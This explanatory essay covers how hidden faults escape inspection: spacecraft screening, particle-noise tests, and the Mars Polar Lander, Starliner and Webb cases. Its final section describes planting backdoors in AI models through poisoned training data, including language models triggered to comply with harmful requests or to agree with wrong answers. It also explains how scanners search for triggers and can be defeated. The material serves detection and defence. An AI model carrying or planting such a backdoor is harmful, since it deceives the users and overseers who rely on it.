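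The 2019 inspection standard leaves out composites, which can fail in ways that metals do not, for example when their layers separate. NASA says no inspection standard covers the wide variety of non-metallic materials. Developers of composite parts have to identify what could damage each part and justify their own inspection methods. Leser and colleagues likewise exclude castings, forgings, welds and 3D-printed parts from their risk estimate, because manufacturing and inspection vary more for these parts.

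Unexpected flaws are the hardest to cover. If a machine overheats or a supplier makes an unusual mistake, it may produce a type of flaw that no study has included. An inspection might still find it, but nobody can say how often. Leser and colleagues call such events process escapes, and a main concern of their assessment was the risk of missing them after an inspection had been dropped. They can include these events in their estimate only if earlier inspections caught some and someone recorded them before scrapping or repairing the part.

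## Screening spacecraft for weak parts and loose debris

Crack inspectors know what kind of flaw they are looking for, but the flaw in a box of electronics could be a poor solder joint under a chip, a badly crimped wire or a part that drifts out of tolerance when it warms up. The box may still work perfectly on the bench, so manufacturers shake and heat finished equipment to make weak parts fail in the factory instead of in orbit. Finding loose debris requires other methods, because a scrap of wire in a sealed part can lie still through every test and cause a short circuit later.

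### Making weak parts fail early

In environmental stress screening, engineers apply stress to hardware to turn latent defects into patent ones, meaning defects that an inspection or a functional test can detect. Caroli and Woo (1994) call this step precipitation. Their *Environmental Stress Screening Process Improvement Study*, written for the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory, compared five American guidebooks on the practice.

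Thermal cycling repeatedly heats and cools the equipment, which strains the joints between materials that expand by different amounts. According to Caroli and Woo, thermal cycling is good at exposing bad crimps, chemical contamination and wrongly installed components. Random vibration, which shakes the equipment across a wide range of frequencies, is better at exposing loose wires, poorly bonded components and stray particles. In burn-in, technicians run parts under power for hours or days, usually hot, so that those likely to fail early do so before installation.

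Manufacturers can screen single circuit boards, complete units or the whole system. A fault is usually cheaper to repair on a bare board, but screening boards one at a time puts no stress on the cables that will connect them.

The US military handbook MIL-HDBK-2164A, *Environmental Stress Screening Process for Electronic Equipment*, recommends screening mainly to expose poor workmanship and marginal parts. Screening exposes design problems only if the design is fragile or earlier tests were too gentle. A design error is in every unit, so removing the weak units from a batch does not get rid of it.

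### Counting what remains

Some manufacturers also estimate how many defects the screening leaves behind. A standard reference for this is MIL-HDBK-344A, *Environmental Stress Screening (ESS) of Electronic Equipment* (1993), which replaced DOD-HDBK-344. The US military revalidated MIL-HDBK-344A in 2007 and 2012.

The accounting uses two shares. The precipitation efficiency, P, is the share of latent defects that the stress turns into failures. The detection efficiency, D, is the share of those failures that the testers notice. Their product is the screening strength, so

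defects remaining = defects entering × (1 − P × D).

Suppose a unit enters the screen with ten latent defects, the stress precipitates 80% of them into failures, and testers detect 90% of those failures. On average, the testers find 7.2 defects and 2.8 remain, of which 2 are still latent and 0.8 are failures the testers missed. More stress might precipitate the latent defects, but finding the missed failures requires a better functional test.

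By the formula, repeating the same screen would leave 2.8 × 0.28, or about 0.8 defects. But if the testers missed some failures because their functional test never exercises the affected circuits, they will miss them again, and about 1.4 defects will remain.

The figures are averages per unit. If defects occur independently, an average of 2.8 leaves only about 6% of units with no defects. For 95% of units to have none, the average would have to fall to 0.05, which requires a screening strength of 99.5%.

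P and D are hard to determine because testers see only the 7.2 defects they find. They would find the same number if 20 defects had entered and the screening strength had been 36%, but then 12.8 defects would remain instead of 2.8. A company that makes thousands of radios can check its estimates against failures in use, but a satellite programme has much less to check against, because it may build only a few units and can rarely get a failed one back to examine.

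Inspections give a rough idea of how many defects can get into hardware. In *The Value of Workmanship Standards*, Plante (2013) reports that 18 circuit boards offered as known good had a total of 180 defects. Many of these may have been departures from NASA's workmanship rules that would never have caused a failure. Plante, who managed those rules, preferred preventing defects to screening for them, and noted that repairs were becoming less acceptable.

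### When the screen does harm

Shaking and heating can also weaken good equipment. Several guidebooks suggest starting with vibration that averages 6 g, or six times the acceleration of gravity, but Caroli and Woo note that others warn this level may harm some types of equipment. Plante's examples include a solder joint that cracked after many thermal cycles.

The formula above doesn't count defects that the screen itself creates, which weaken the case for screening as manufacturing improves. Suppose the screen in the example creates an average of 0.1 new defects per unit. That is small compared with the 7.2 it removes. But if better manufacturing has already cut incoming defects to 0.1 per unit, the screen removes only 0.072 and creates 0.1, so units leave with more defects on average than they had before.

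To choose a safe vibration level for the screen, engineers can shake a sample harder and harder until it reaches its limit, then base the level on that limit. The sample has to be expendable, and Plante gives the cost of destroying units as one reason suppliers do less qualification testing than they used to.

Shaking can also turn sound hardware into debris, as when fasteners came loose from the Webb telescope during an acoustic test in 2018.

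### Keeping debris out

Keeping debris out of a spacecraft is easier than finding it afterwards. NASA Langley's *Foreign Object Damage (FOD) Prevention Program* (2025), the research centre's current rules on debris, starts with design. Designers can eliminate or seal spaces where objects might lodge, put screens over openings, add ports for inspection and cleaning, and choose fasteners that do not shed debris during installation.

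Langley sorts sensitive work areas into three levels of risk, called awareness, control and critical. In a critical area, workers may not bring in keys, jewellery or wallets, and they need authorisation to use a phone. They bring only what the task requires and tether any tool that could do damage or be hard to retrieve if dropped. Nuts, bolts and screws come in kits packed for each task. Workers clean as they go, before debris can move out of sight, and return every tool to its own place afterwards.

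Unlike inspection, counting does not require anyone to see inside the hardware. If a worker takes in twelve screws, fits ten and brings two back, none of the twelve is loose inside. But a count misses anything that nobody counted, such as a metal shaving, a drop of solder or the broken tip of a tool that a worker returned without checking it.

If a worker loses something in a control or critical area, all work stops for a search, which may involve removing parts or X-raying the hardware. If nobody finds the item, managers can allow work to resume with the agreement of Langley's safety office, but someone has to document the reasons. The managers are then accepting a known risk that the item is still inside the hardware.

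Protective covers can become debris, as the cloth in the Air Force satellite's propellant line probably did. Langley tells staff to use colours that stand out from the hardware and to attach streamers to critical items that they must remove before flight.

Lowrey described a similar system of zones at NASA's Marshall centre in 2010. NASA then required flight projects to follow NAS 412, an industry standard written mainly for aircraft, where the main worry is that an engine will suck in a loose object. Marshall added rules for spacecraft, including protection from leaks. A water valve once failed overnight and flooded a room where uncovered flight hardware stood ready to ship. Marshall now tells workers to look up as well as down when they check an area. Langley bases its rules on NASA's quality requirements, NPR 8735.2, and no longer cites NPD 8730.5, which NASA has cancelled.

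Teams often photograph the inside of a compartment before closing it for the last time, so that they can check for a missing washer later without reopening it. A photograph shows only what faces the camera. X-rays can penetrate a closed part, but aluminium and silicon show up much less clearly than gold or solder.

### Listening for loose particles

A tiny particle inside a sealed electronic part can connect two conductors and cause a short circuit. After investigators traced the failure of a Delta rocket to a bit of loose wire in a component, NASA paid several companies to develop ways of finding such particles without opening the part. Particle impact noise detection (PIND) grew out of that work, according to *An Evaluation of Particle Impact Noise Detection (PIND) Testing*, a review for the US Army by Kerns, Love and Ruwe (1981).

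A technician mounts the part on a sensor attached to a vibrating table. If there is a loose particle inside, the sensor picks up the ultrasound from its impacts. MIL-STD-883G's *Particle Impact Noise Detection Test* (2004) sets out the procedure for microcircuits, though the US military has since revised the standard. The technician gives the part three shocks of about 1,000 g to free any stuck particle, then vibrates it for about three seconds. She runs this sequence four times and rejects the part if she detects any burst of noise above the background.

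The stronger of the two vibration settings peaks at 20 g, and its frequency depends on the height of the cavity inside the part. For a cavity 1.8 mm high, the frequency is 75 Hz, which makes the table's total travel 1.8 mm as well. Relays have a separate method, MIL-STD-202G's *Particle Impact Noise Detection (PIND)*, because their own moving parts make noise.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center found that the test for loose particles detected an average of about 45% of contaminated parts, as NASA Spinoff reported in *Loose Particle Detection* (1981). Many other military screens have detection rates of 90% or more, according to Kerns and colleagues.

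They also describe a large Goddard trial in which John Adolphsen circulated 297 parts, some "seeded" with a known particle, among aerospace companies. About a hundred companies had agreed to take part. Detection rates varied widely, and the companies that caught the most seeded parts also rejected the most clean ones, as would be expected if some operators set a lower threshold for what counts as a noise. Adolphsen also found that particles became harder to detect as a part went through more tests. Allowing for this raised his estimate of the detection rate from 30% to about 44%, so the published 45% probably describes fresh parts better than parts already tested several times.

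Hilten, Lederer and colleagues (1979), in *Loose-Particle Detection in Microelectronic Devices*, ran a more controlled study at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. They tested 252 parts seven times each. A supplier had sealed a single particle, usually a metal sphere between 0.025 and 0.13 mm across, into 198 of them and left the other 54 clean. Except for parts with the smallest particles, the supplier had chosen seeded parts that gave a signal in four tests in a row, so these should have been easy to detect.

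At fixed vibration frequencies, Hilten and colleagues detected about 39% to 55% of the parts seeded with particles. They detected 67% of those in metal packages but only 23% of those in wholly or partly ceramic packages. Heavier particles were generally easier to detect. In another set of parts, they found the particle in 21 out of 23, but those packages had no chip or wires inside. Detection rates measured on simplified parts can therefore be much too high.

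### Why repeating the test helps less than expected

In the Bureau's study, 66 of the 198 seeded parts passed all seven trials, so repeating the test did not fully make up for its low detection rate. If each trial had missed 55% of contaminated parts independently, three trials would have missed 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 17%, and seven would have missed about 1.5%, or 3 of the 198 parts.

Package type explains some of the difference. If half the seeded parts had been ceramic, with a 77% chance of a miss each time, about 16 parts would have passed every trial. Most of the remaining parts probably contained stuck particles.

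Particles can get stuck during the test, and stuck particles give no signal. Films shot through a window in a part's lid show particles hitting the inside every few milliseconds at first, then more and more of them coming to rest. Static electricity seems to be one cause. The supplier told Hilten and colleagues that some small lead particles needed shocks of up to 9,000 g to come loose, several times what the test delivers. Keister and Caruso (1977), in *Sensitivities of particle impact noise detection*, looked for ways to free trapped particles.

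Some of the labels in the Bureau's study may be wrong. Hilten and colleagues found that their shock machine delivered about 1.5 times the maximum shock allowed at the time, which might have wedged some particles in place and broken other material loose. Six of the 54 parts labelled clean gave a signal in all seven trials, although they had passed an X-ray inspection and four particle tests before delivery. The supplier opened a few of the parts labelled clean and found a broken lead in at least one. When it retested the whole set, its new results agreed better with the Bureau's than with its own original labels.

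A particle cannot leave a sealed part, so a part seeded with one still contains it after passing seven times, unless the supplier mislabelled the part. That particle could come loose in flight.

Suppose, for example, that a third of particles are stuck too firmly for the test ever to shake them loose, and that each pass catches 67.5% of the others. The first pass then catches 45% of contaminated parts, as before. But three passes miss 36% of them instead of 17%, and even a hundred passes would miss a third.

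Kerns and colleagues also summarise a Teledyne study in which R. F. S. David tested 60 parts three times each. Each test missed about 40% of the contaminated parts, and the correlation between one test and the next was about 0.6. These figures imply that a contaminated part missed once had about a 76% chance of being missed again, compared with about 40% if the misses had been independent.

### When the test creates particles

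David reported that testing damaged about 10% of the parts. Vibration can break off a fragment inside a clean part, so the test can create the defect it is meant to find.

In *Statistical modeling for particle impact noise detection testing* (Sandia National Laboratories), Prairie and Zimmer built a model that accounts for this using four quantities: the rate at which parts are contaminated before the test, the rate at which the vibration creates particles, the escape rate and the false alarm rate. The model closely fitted results from many tests on one type of transistor.

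A rough calculation shows how the four rates interact. Suppose 5% of 10,000 parts contain a particle, and the test creates a particle in 1% of the clean parts, catches 45% of contaminated parts, whether the particle is old or new, and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones. About 8,790 parts pass, of which about 330 (3.7%) are contaminated. About 1,210 fail, of which about 940 are clean. If only 1% of the parts had been contaminated before the test, the contamination rate would have risen to 1.2% among the parts that passed.

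The number of rejections alone is not enough to identify which of the four rates is responsible. Repeated passes help narrow it down, because the original loose particles gradually run out while false alarms and newly created particles keep appearing. If the rejection rate levels off well above zero, the original contamination is probably not the main cause.

Kerns and colleagues argued that the industry should not use a test that correctly predicts contamination only about half the time. But by their figures the test rejects no more than 25% of clean parts, so a pass is still some evidence that a part is clean. Whether the test is worth running depends on how many parts were contaminated at the start and how much damage the test does.

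They recommended that industry stop using it, except possibly for equipment that needs extremely high reliability, such as satellites. Adolphsen recommended it for critical missions if laboratories first proved their ability. For spacecraft, these recommendations are similar, because throwing away some good transistors costs little compared with losing a satellite.

These detection rates are from around 1980 or earlier, when the rules allowed technicians to apply shocks by holding a copper rod against the vibrating part. MIL-STD-883G requires a more consistent shock, so a modern laboratory may do better, but it would have to show this by testing seeded parts.

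### Accepting a lot

Buyers can use the test to decide whether to accept a lot. Under MIL-STD-883G, the laboratory tests every part, removes the rejects and repeats the test on the rest, up to five times. The lot can pass on any run that rejects fewer than 1% of the parts, as long as the total rejected does not exceed 25%. A lot with fewer than 100 parts must pass with no rejects. The manufacturer may not use the test beforehand to remove bad parts, and may not resubmit a lot that fails.

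A falling rejection rate could mean that few contaminated parts are left, or that the remaining particles are stuck. For example, suppose 100 parts in a lot of 1,000 are contaminated and, as before, a third of the particles are permanently stuck. If there are no false alarms and the test creates no particles, the first run rejects 45 parts, the second about 15 and the third about 5. The third run's rejection rate is below 1%, so the lot passes, but about 36 of the remaining 936 parts still contain a particle. That is 3.8%, down from 10% but well above the 1% in the rule.

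False alarms can make a clean lot fail. If a laboratory wrongly rejected 10% of clean parts on every run, no run would get below the 1% needed to pass, and total rejections would exceed the 25% limit on the third run. David compared testing until fewer than 1% of parts fail to playing Russian roulette an infinite number of times.

Kerns and colleagues wanted manufacturers to clean parts rigorously just before sealing them and to insulate closely spaced conductors. The insulation prevents a loose conductive particle that every test missed from touching the conductors and causing a short circuit. Engineers have to show that the coating has no gaps, which they can check before sealing the part. Insulation doesn't help in relays, whose contacts must be bare to work.

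## Design and software faults that passed spacecraft testing

Screening can find manufacturing defects because they vary from unit to unit, but it cannot find a design error that every unit shares. Every copy of a program has the same faults, and vibration testing does not alter the code. A software fault appears only when the program receives inputs that trigger it, and a backup computer running the same program on the same inputs will fail too.

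Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, had a hardware fault that testing caught and a software fault that it missed. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), two cells of the main battery short-circuited in vibration tests because their insulators were poorly secured. Engineers had no time to replace the whole lot of cells, so they used X-rays to pick out the good ones and built a battery that passed its tests. No vibration test could have exposed the software fault, which probably destroyed the spacecraft.

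Engineers look for design and software faults mostly by having people check the work and by running tests that resemble the mission. In an independent review, experts from outside the project examine the design and the evidence for it. An end-to-end test runs a mission sequence from start to finish on the real system or a close copy, ideally under flight conditions, a practice called "test as you fly". In fault injection, testers introduce a fault, such as a dead sensor, to see whether the system copes. A forensic audit re-examines finished hardware through its drawings and its parts and inspection records.

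None of these checks has a measured detection limit like a crack inspector's. Technicians can grow hundreds of similar cracks to test an inspector, but nobody has a representative set of design mistakes to test these checks.

### A false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore shut the engines down as soon as any one leg's sensor indicated touchdown on two successive readings, 10 milliseconds apart.

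The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software was already reading the sensors, although it could not stop the engines until the radar measured a height of 40 metres. If the software read the false signal twice in a row, it stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared the entry.

At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. Because the sensor had passed and a touchdown was stored, the software then shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers working on a similar lander for 2001 fixed the fault by adding one line of code that clears the stored touchdown at each reading.

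A false signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and one longer than 20 milliseconds was certain to. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or more. Any leg could stop the engines, which protected the lander if one sensor missed the touchdown but also meant that a false signal from any of the three legs could cause a crash.

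The JPL Special Review Board, appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, found several checks that could have caught the fault. The first was a written requirement not to use the sensor data above a set height. It was meant to guard against false signals but did not mention them. The software specification omitted the requirement, and testers worked from that specification, so nobody tested it.

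A leg test on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without considering these signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about them, did not attend the review.

In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which might have exposed the fault. But the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software could not register their signals. Technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads and nothing happened. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got the right response, but nobody repeated the leg deployment.

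Testers had also tried fault injection by simulating a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored that sensor and stopped the engines when the others detected the ground. This gave the engineers some confidence in the code, but the testers had not simulated a signal that came and went.

An independent review was the last chance to catch the fault. After losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, the laboratory asked more than 50 senior experts to draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail. The experts included a premature touchdown signal, the failure that probably destroyed the lander. But they had no concerns about it after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing, and that description of the code turned out to be wrong.

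A test engineer found the fault by accident after the loss. While working on the 2001 lander, he signalled touchdown too early by pressing a button, let go when he realised his mistake, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

The lander's code certainly contained the software fault. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes of the loss, but it had little doubt that the fault was responsible.

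Investigators also found a second software fault. If the lander's radio receiver failed during landing, the software was supposed to switch to a backup after a period without commands. But it would not start counting until it had received a command after landing, which a failed receiver could not pick up. Integration tests missed this because the testers set up the receiver failure by sending commands after each simulated landing, which gave the software a command it would not have received on Mars.

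### Two errors in one Starliner flight

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew in December 2019 to test it before carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Starliner set its mission clock from the rocket's clock. NASA explained that it did so before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. After separating from the rocket, the capsule carried out manoeuvres for the wrong point in the mission. It used so much fuel that it could not reach the station, Aerospace America reports.

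NASA and Boeing then reviewed the software for other phases of the flight and found an error in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module before re-entry. According to SpaceNews, this error could have damaged the spacecraft. Engineers corrected it while Starliner was in orbit. If the clock had worked, they might not have reviewed the software in time to find the second error.

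No one had run an end-to-end test before Starliner's first spaceflight, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020). ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner’s botched first spaceflight* (2020) reports that Boeing acknowledged it had not done full and adequate software testing. A test from countdown to landing would have exercised both faulty sequences.

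To expose the fault, the test would still have needed a realistic simulation of the rocket. If the simulated rocket had supplied the correct time from the start, the capsule could have read the clock too early and passed. NASA's review team therefore asked for simulators similar enough to the flight system to expose such problems.

The review made 80 recommendations, by NASA's final count. Only seven called for changes to the software itself, while 21 concerned testing and simulation, ten concerned software requirements and 35 concerned processes and operations. This balance makes sense because rewriting two faulty sequences would not correct other errors that the same process may have let through.

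In both the Starliner and Mars Polar Lander cases, finding one fault led people to search for others, and they found one. A fault that gets past several checks is evidence that those checks can miss faults, so it should raise estimates of how many others remain. The review board for the James Webb Space Telescope reasoned this way in 2018.

### Searching the Webb telescope for more

Webb's sunshield had to be folded for launch and opened in space. Bolts with locking nuts held covers over its folded membranes. To reduce the risk of the fasteners snagging the membranes, workers tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts, so the nuts did not lock properly. After an acoustic test, which shakes a spacecraft with loud sound, engineers found loose hardware in the lower part of the spacecraft.

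A test did reveal this fault, because its effect was mechanical, but only late in assembly, when repairs took months. In its report, which NASA (2018) published with the agency's replies, the review board said the problem should have been found earlier. If the instructions called for flush nuts, an inspector who followed them would have passed every one, so catching the fault at inspection would have required someone to ask whether a nut tightened that way would still lock.

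The board called faults in the finished observatory "embedded problems" if analysis, inspection and testing had not detected them. Its other main example was a set of propulsion valves that workers had cleaned with an unsuitable solvent because nobody had checked with the manufacturer. Since these two problems had gone unnoticed for so long, the board reasoned that there might be others and recommended an audit to look for them.

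In his *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2018), the board's chair, Thomas Young, said that about 307 parts with no backup had to work for the telescope to unfold, compared with 75 for the landing of a Mars rover in 2012. Engineers could not rehearse the whole sequence in realistic conditions because the complete observatory was too large to unfold in a vacuum chamber (GAO, *James Webb Space Telescope*, 2020). They instead tested smaller components in simulated space conditions, unfolded larger assemblies in ordinary air, and used analysis and simulation to cover the rest.

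The *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019) describes how NASA and the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, each carried out an audit. NASA chose what to examine by assessing risk, while Northrop Grumman relied more on its engineers' experience of where problems tend to arise.

One audit checked 832 drawings for fasteners that might work loose and flagged 19 drawings that departed from Northrop Grumman's standard practice. Another found omissions in the tests of the repair to the sunshield covers. Engineers corrected a model and worked out more realistic loads, which required more testing. A clearance check showed that the redesigned covers could move further than expected and damage a radiator, so the covers needed bumpers.

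The auditors also found from inspection paperwork that a stud in a device for releasing the sunshield membrane had received the wrong heat treatment. The stud had passed a strength test despite this, so the project kept it, but the auditors then checked other paperwork for similar confusion.

The board said that the audits had found no catastrophic missteps or embedded problems but had led to useful corrections. It rated the response "appropriate with additional work needed". The auditors had left out several areas, including propulsion, electronics and the module containing the telescope and its instruments, except where these overlapped with something they did examine. They said that other audits or extensive tests had already covered them. The board wanted a combined report that justified the exclusions. It also asked NASA to audit the telescope module anyway, because it considered the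 module too important to skip, even though a hidden problem there was unlikely. By January 2020, according to GAO, NASA had addressed all the board's recommendations, though sometimes not in the way the board had proposed.

The lack of catastrophic findings is hard to interpret without knowing how many such problems the auditors would have missed. Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, ten of which are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's problems, so its 15 may be about half of all the problems. That suggests a total of 30, of which the two teams have found 25. The board's report gives no such counts for Webb. An estimate based on them would probably have been too low, because the teams shared their findings and, like the teams in Knight and Leveson's experiment, may have overlooked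 the same problems.

Webb's managers kept lists of the remaining risks. The 2018 report names four main sources: conditions that engineers cannot reproduce on the ground, parts without a backup, repairs that may not have worked, and "unverified failures", whose root cause nobody could determine. In 2019 there were 21 unverified failures, which the board called "in family" with other large, complex spacecraft, meaning that Webb was not unusual in this respect. The comparison does not show how likely it was that one of the 21 would end the mission.

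### What one success shows

Webb launched on 25 December 2021 and finished unfolding two weeks later. By the zero-failure calculation, one success in one attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95%. Counting the 307 items separately doesn't help much. If they were equally reliable and independent, their success shows with the same confidence that each had less than about a 1% chance of failing, but for the whole sequence to have a 95% chance of working, each item's chance of failing would have to be below about one in 6,000.

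The success is also weak evidence that the audits had found everything serious. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that a serious fault remained, and that such a fault had a 30% chance of ruining the deployment. The success should lower their estimate that the fault was there only to about 41%. That remaining uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to reuse the design or rely on the same kind of audit, though hardly for Webb's own sunshield, which will never have to unfold again.

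Mars Polar Lander could also have landed safely with its software fault undetected. If each leg's false signal had lasted 12 milliseconds, it would have covered two readings only one time in five. Assuming the three legs were independent, the lander would have had about an even chance of avoiding the early shutdown. NASA might then have launched the next lander with the same code.

Boeing completed all 80 recommended actions before Starliner's second uncrewed flight. Stuck valves then stopped a launch attempt in 2021. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three of its thrusters failed during the mission. Aerospace America quotes a later criticism that investigations of Starliner's problems did not find the root cause. NASA put two astronauts on the next flight, in 2024. According to WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Florida, NASA released a report in February 2026 that classed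 that flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and cited hardware failures and concerns about the programme's leadership.

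## Planting backdoors in models and scanning for them

The touchdown fault in Mars Polar Lander's code was unintentional, and a test engineer eventually found it by accident. A planted backdoor is much less likely to be found that way, because the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary tests will not contain. People who scan AI models for backdoors therefore look for traces that the planting leaves behind, such as unusual weights or a short input with far too much influence over the output.

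### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the answers in its training examples. An attacker can poison the training data by adding examples that pair a trigger with the answer she wants. Suppose she adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on each, labeled as speed limit signs. Only the sticker reliably separates these pictures from ordinary stop signs, so the model learns to rely on it. The ordinary pictures keep their correct labels, so the model's accuracy on them hardly changes.

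Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a road-sign classifier with a backdoor like this in 2017 and called such models BadNets. They worried about customers who download a model, or pay someone else to train one, and then check only its accuracy.

Language models learn from text on the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

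A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The planted backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a little ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Gibberish is easy to measure, but much less useful to an attacker than, say, insecure code. In smaller experiments, the team made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so one planted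 early may not survive until release. The experiments leave open whether 250 documents could plant subtler behaviour or affect a much larger model.

With so few poisoned documents, spot checks of training data are nearly useless. If the documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can check every document and should easily flag strings of random tokens, but poisoned examples in normal prose would be harder to flag.

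A buyer who receives only the finished model has no training data to check. In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme with such buyers in mind. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its teams settled on trigger inversion and weight analysis as the two ways to detect backdoors.

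### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known early version for image classifiers. It relies on the backdoor being a shortcut to a particular label. Making a clean model label every picture "speed limit" usually takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor to that label.

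For each class t, the method looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The search then picks the m and Δ that minimise

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|,

where the average is over a set of clean pictures. The loss is low when the model f assigns the altered pictures to class t, and |m| is the sum of all the mask's values, so the search prefers small patches. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the method adjusts it so that the patch works on nearly every picture. With white-box access, a computer can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss, and repeat this until the patch stops improving.

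This gives one mask size per class, and an outlier test checks whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 60 and 63 pixels. The median is 54.5, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying 4 by 1.4826 gives 5.9, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a bell curve. The smallest mask is 42.5 pixels below the median, or 7.2 times this value. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask size is more than 2 times this value below the median. It uses medians because a very small mask would distort the mean and standard deviation.

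A threshold of 2 can produce many false alarms for a model with many classes. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The test would then wrongly flag about one in five clean models with ten classes, and about nine in ten clean models with a hundred classes.

The method also relies on the trigger being small and working on any picture. If the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image, the target class may need as large a mask as the other classes. If the trigger works only on stop signs, a search for a single patch that works on every kind of picture may not find it.

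The search is harder in text because tokens can't change gradually the way a pixel's color can. Following small improvements can therefore lead to a point that corresponds to no real word, and there are far too many phrases to try them all. PICCOLO, a TrojAI method, represents words in a form that can change smoothly, so the search can work as it does for images.

An inspector of an image classifier can also try each class as the possible target, but a backdoor in a language model could target any sentence or behavior. A word with a strong effect on the output is also not suspicious in itself, since a program that sorts film reviews should react to "dreadful".

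In one competition, gradient-based methods for recovering triggers planted in language models scored about 0.16 out of 1, roughly the same as guessing random sentences (cited in Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*).

### Comparing weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) examines the final layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The detector averages each row and looks for an outlier, because the average for a backdoor's target class tends to stand out. It clearly separated clean TrojAI models from ones whose trigger was a small polygon. The other rows provide the baseline, so the inspector does not need a second model for comparison.

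Other weight statistics are hard to interpret without a set of reference models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses a linear classifier trained on models already labelled clean or poisoned. The classifier multiplies each number it takes from a model by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. TrojAI teams also compared eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies certain inputs, and measures of how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change.

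Even two clean models can be hard to compare. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change how a network behaves, but it moves many of the network's weights. Sorting the weights within each block before comparing them removes this difference.

Reference models serve the same purpose as a crack inspector's specimens and have the same limitation. They need to resemble the suspect model in design and training, and a detector trained on them may recognize only the kinds of backdoor they contain. Training hundreds of reference models is feasible for a small image classifier, but not for a model that cost millions to train.

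If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model (one that somebody has trained further on a smaller dataset), clean fine-tuned versions of the same model can serve as references. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference affects the model's early processing of each token. These raw scores are almost useless. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78, because the scores mostly reflect the public model that both started from. Khilar therefore calculates

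z = (s − μ) / σ

for each token, where s is its score for the suspect, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in comparisons between clean models. Five clean models and one separate reference are enough. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger.

One model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result. By the zero-failure calculation, the miss rate could still be as high as 19%, and the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases. The models were small, with a few hundred million weights each. The method returns a top token even for a clean model, so someone still has to check whether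 that token changes the model's behaviour. Khilar also found that attackers who know how the method works can defeat it.

### What the TrojAI tests found

For TrojAI, NIST trained many clean and backdoored models and withheld some of them from the competing teams. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which the testers ran on the withheld models, so teams could not tune their detectors to the test models. The programme covered image recognition, language, cybersecurity and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It scored detectors partly by ROC-AUC.

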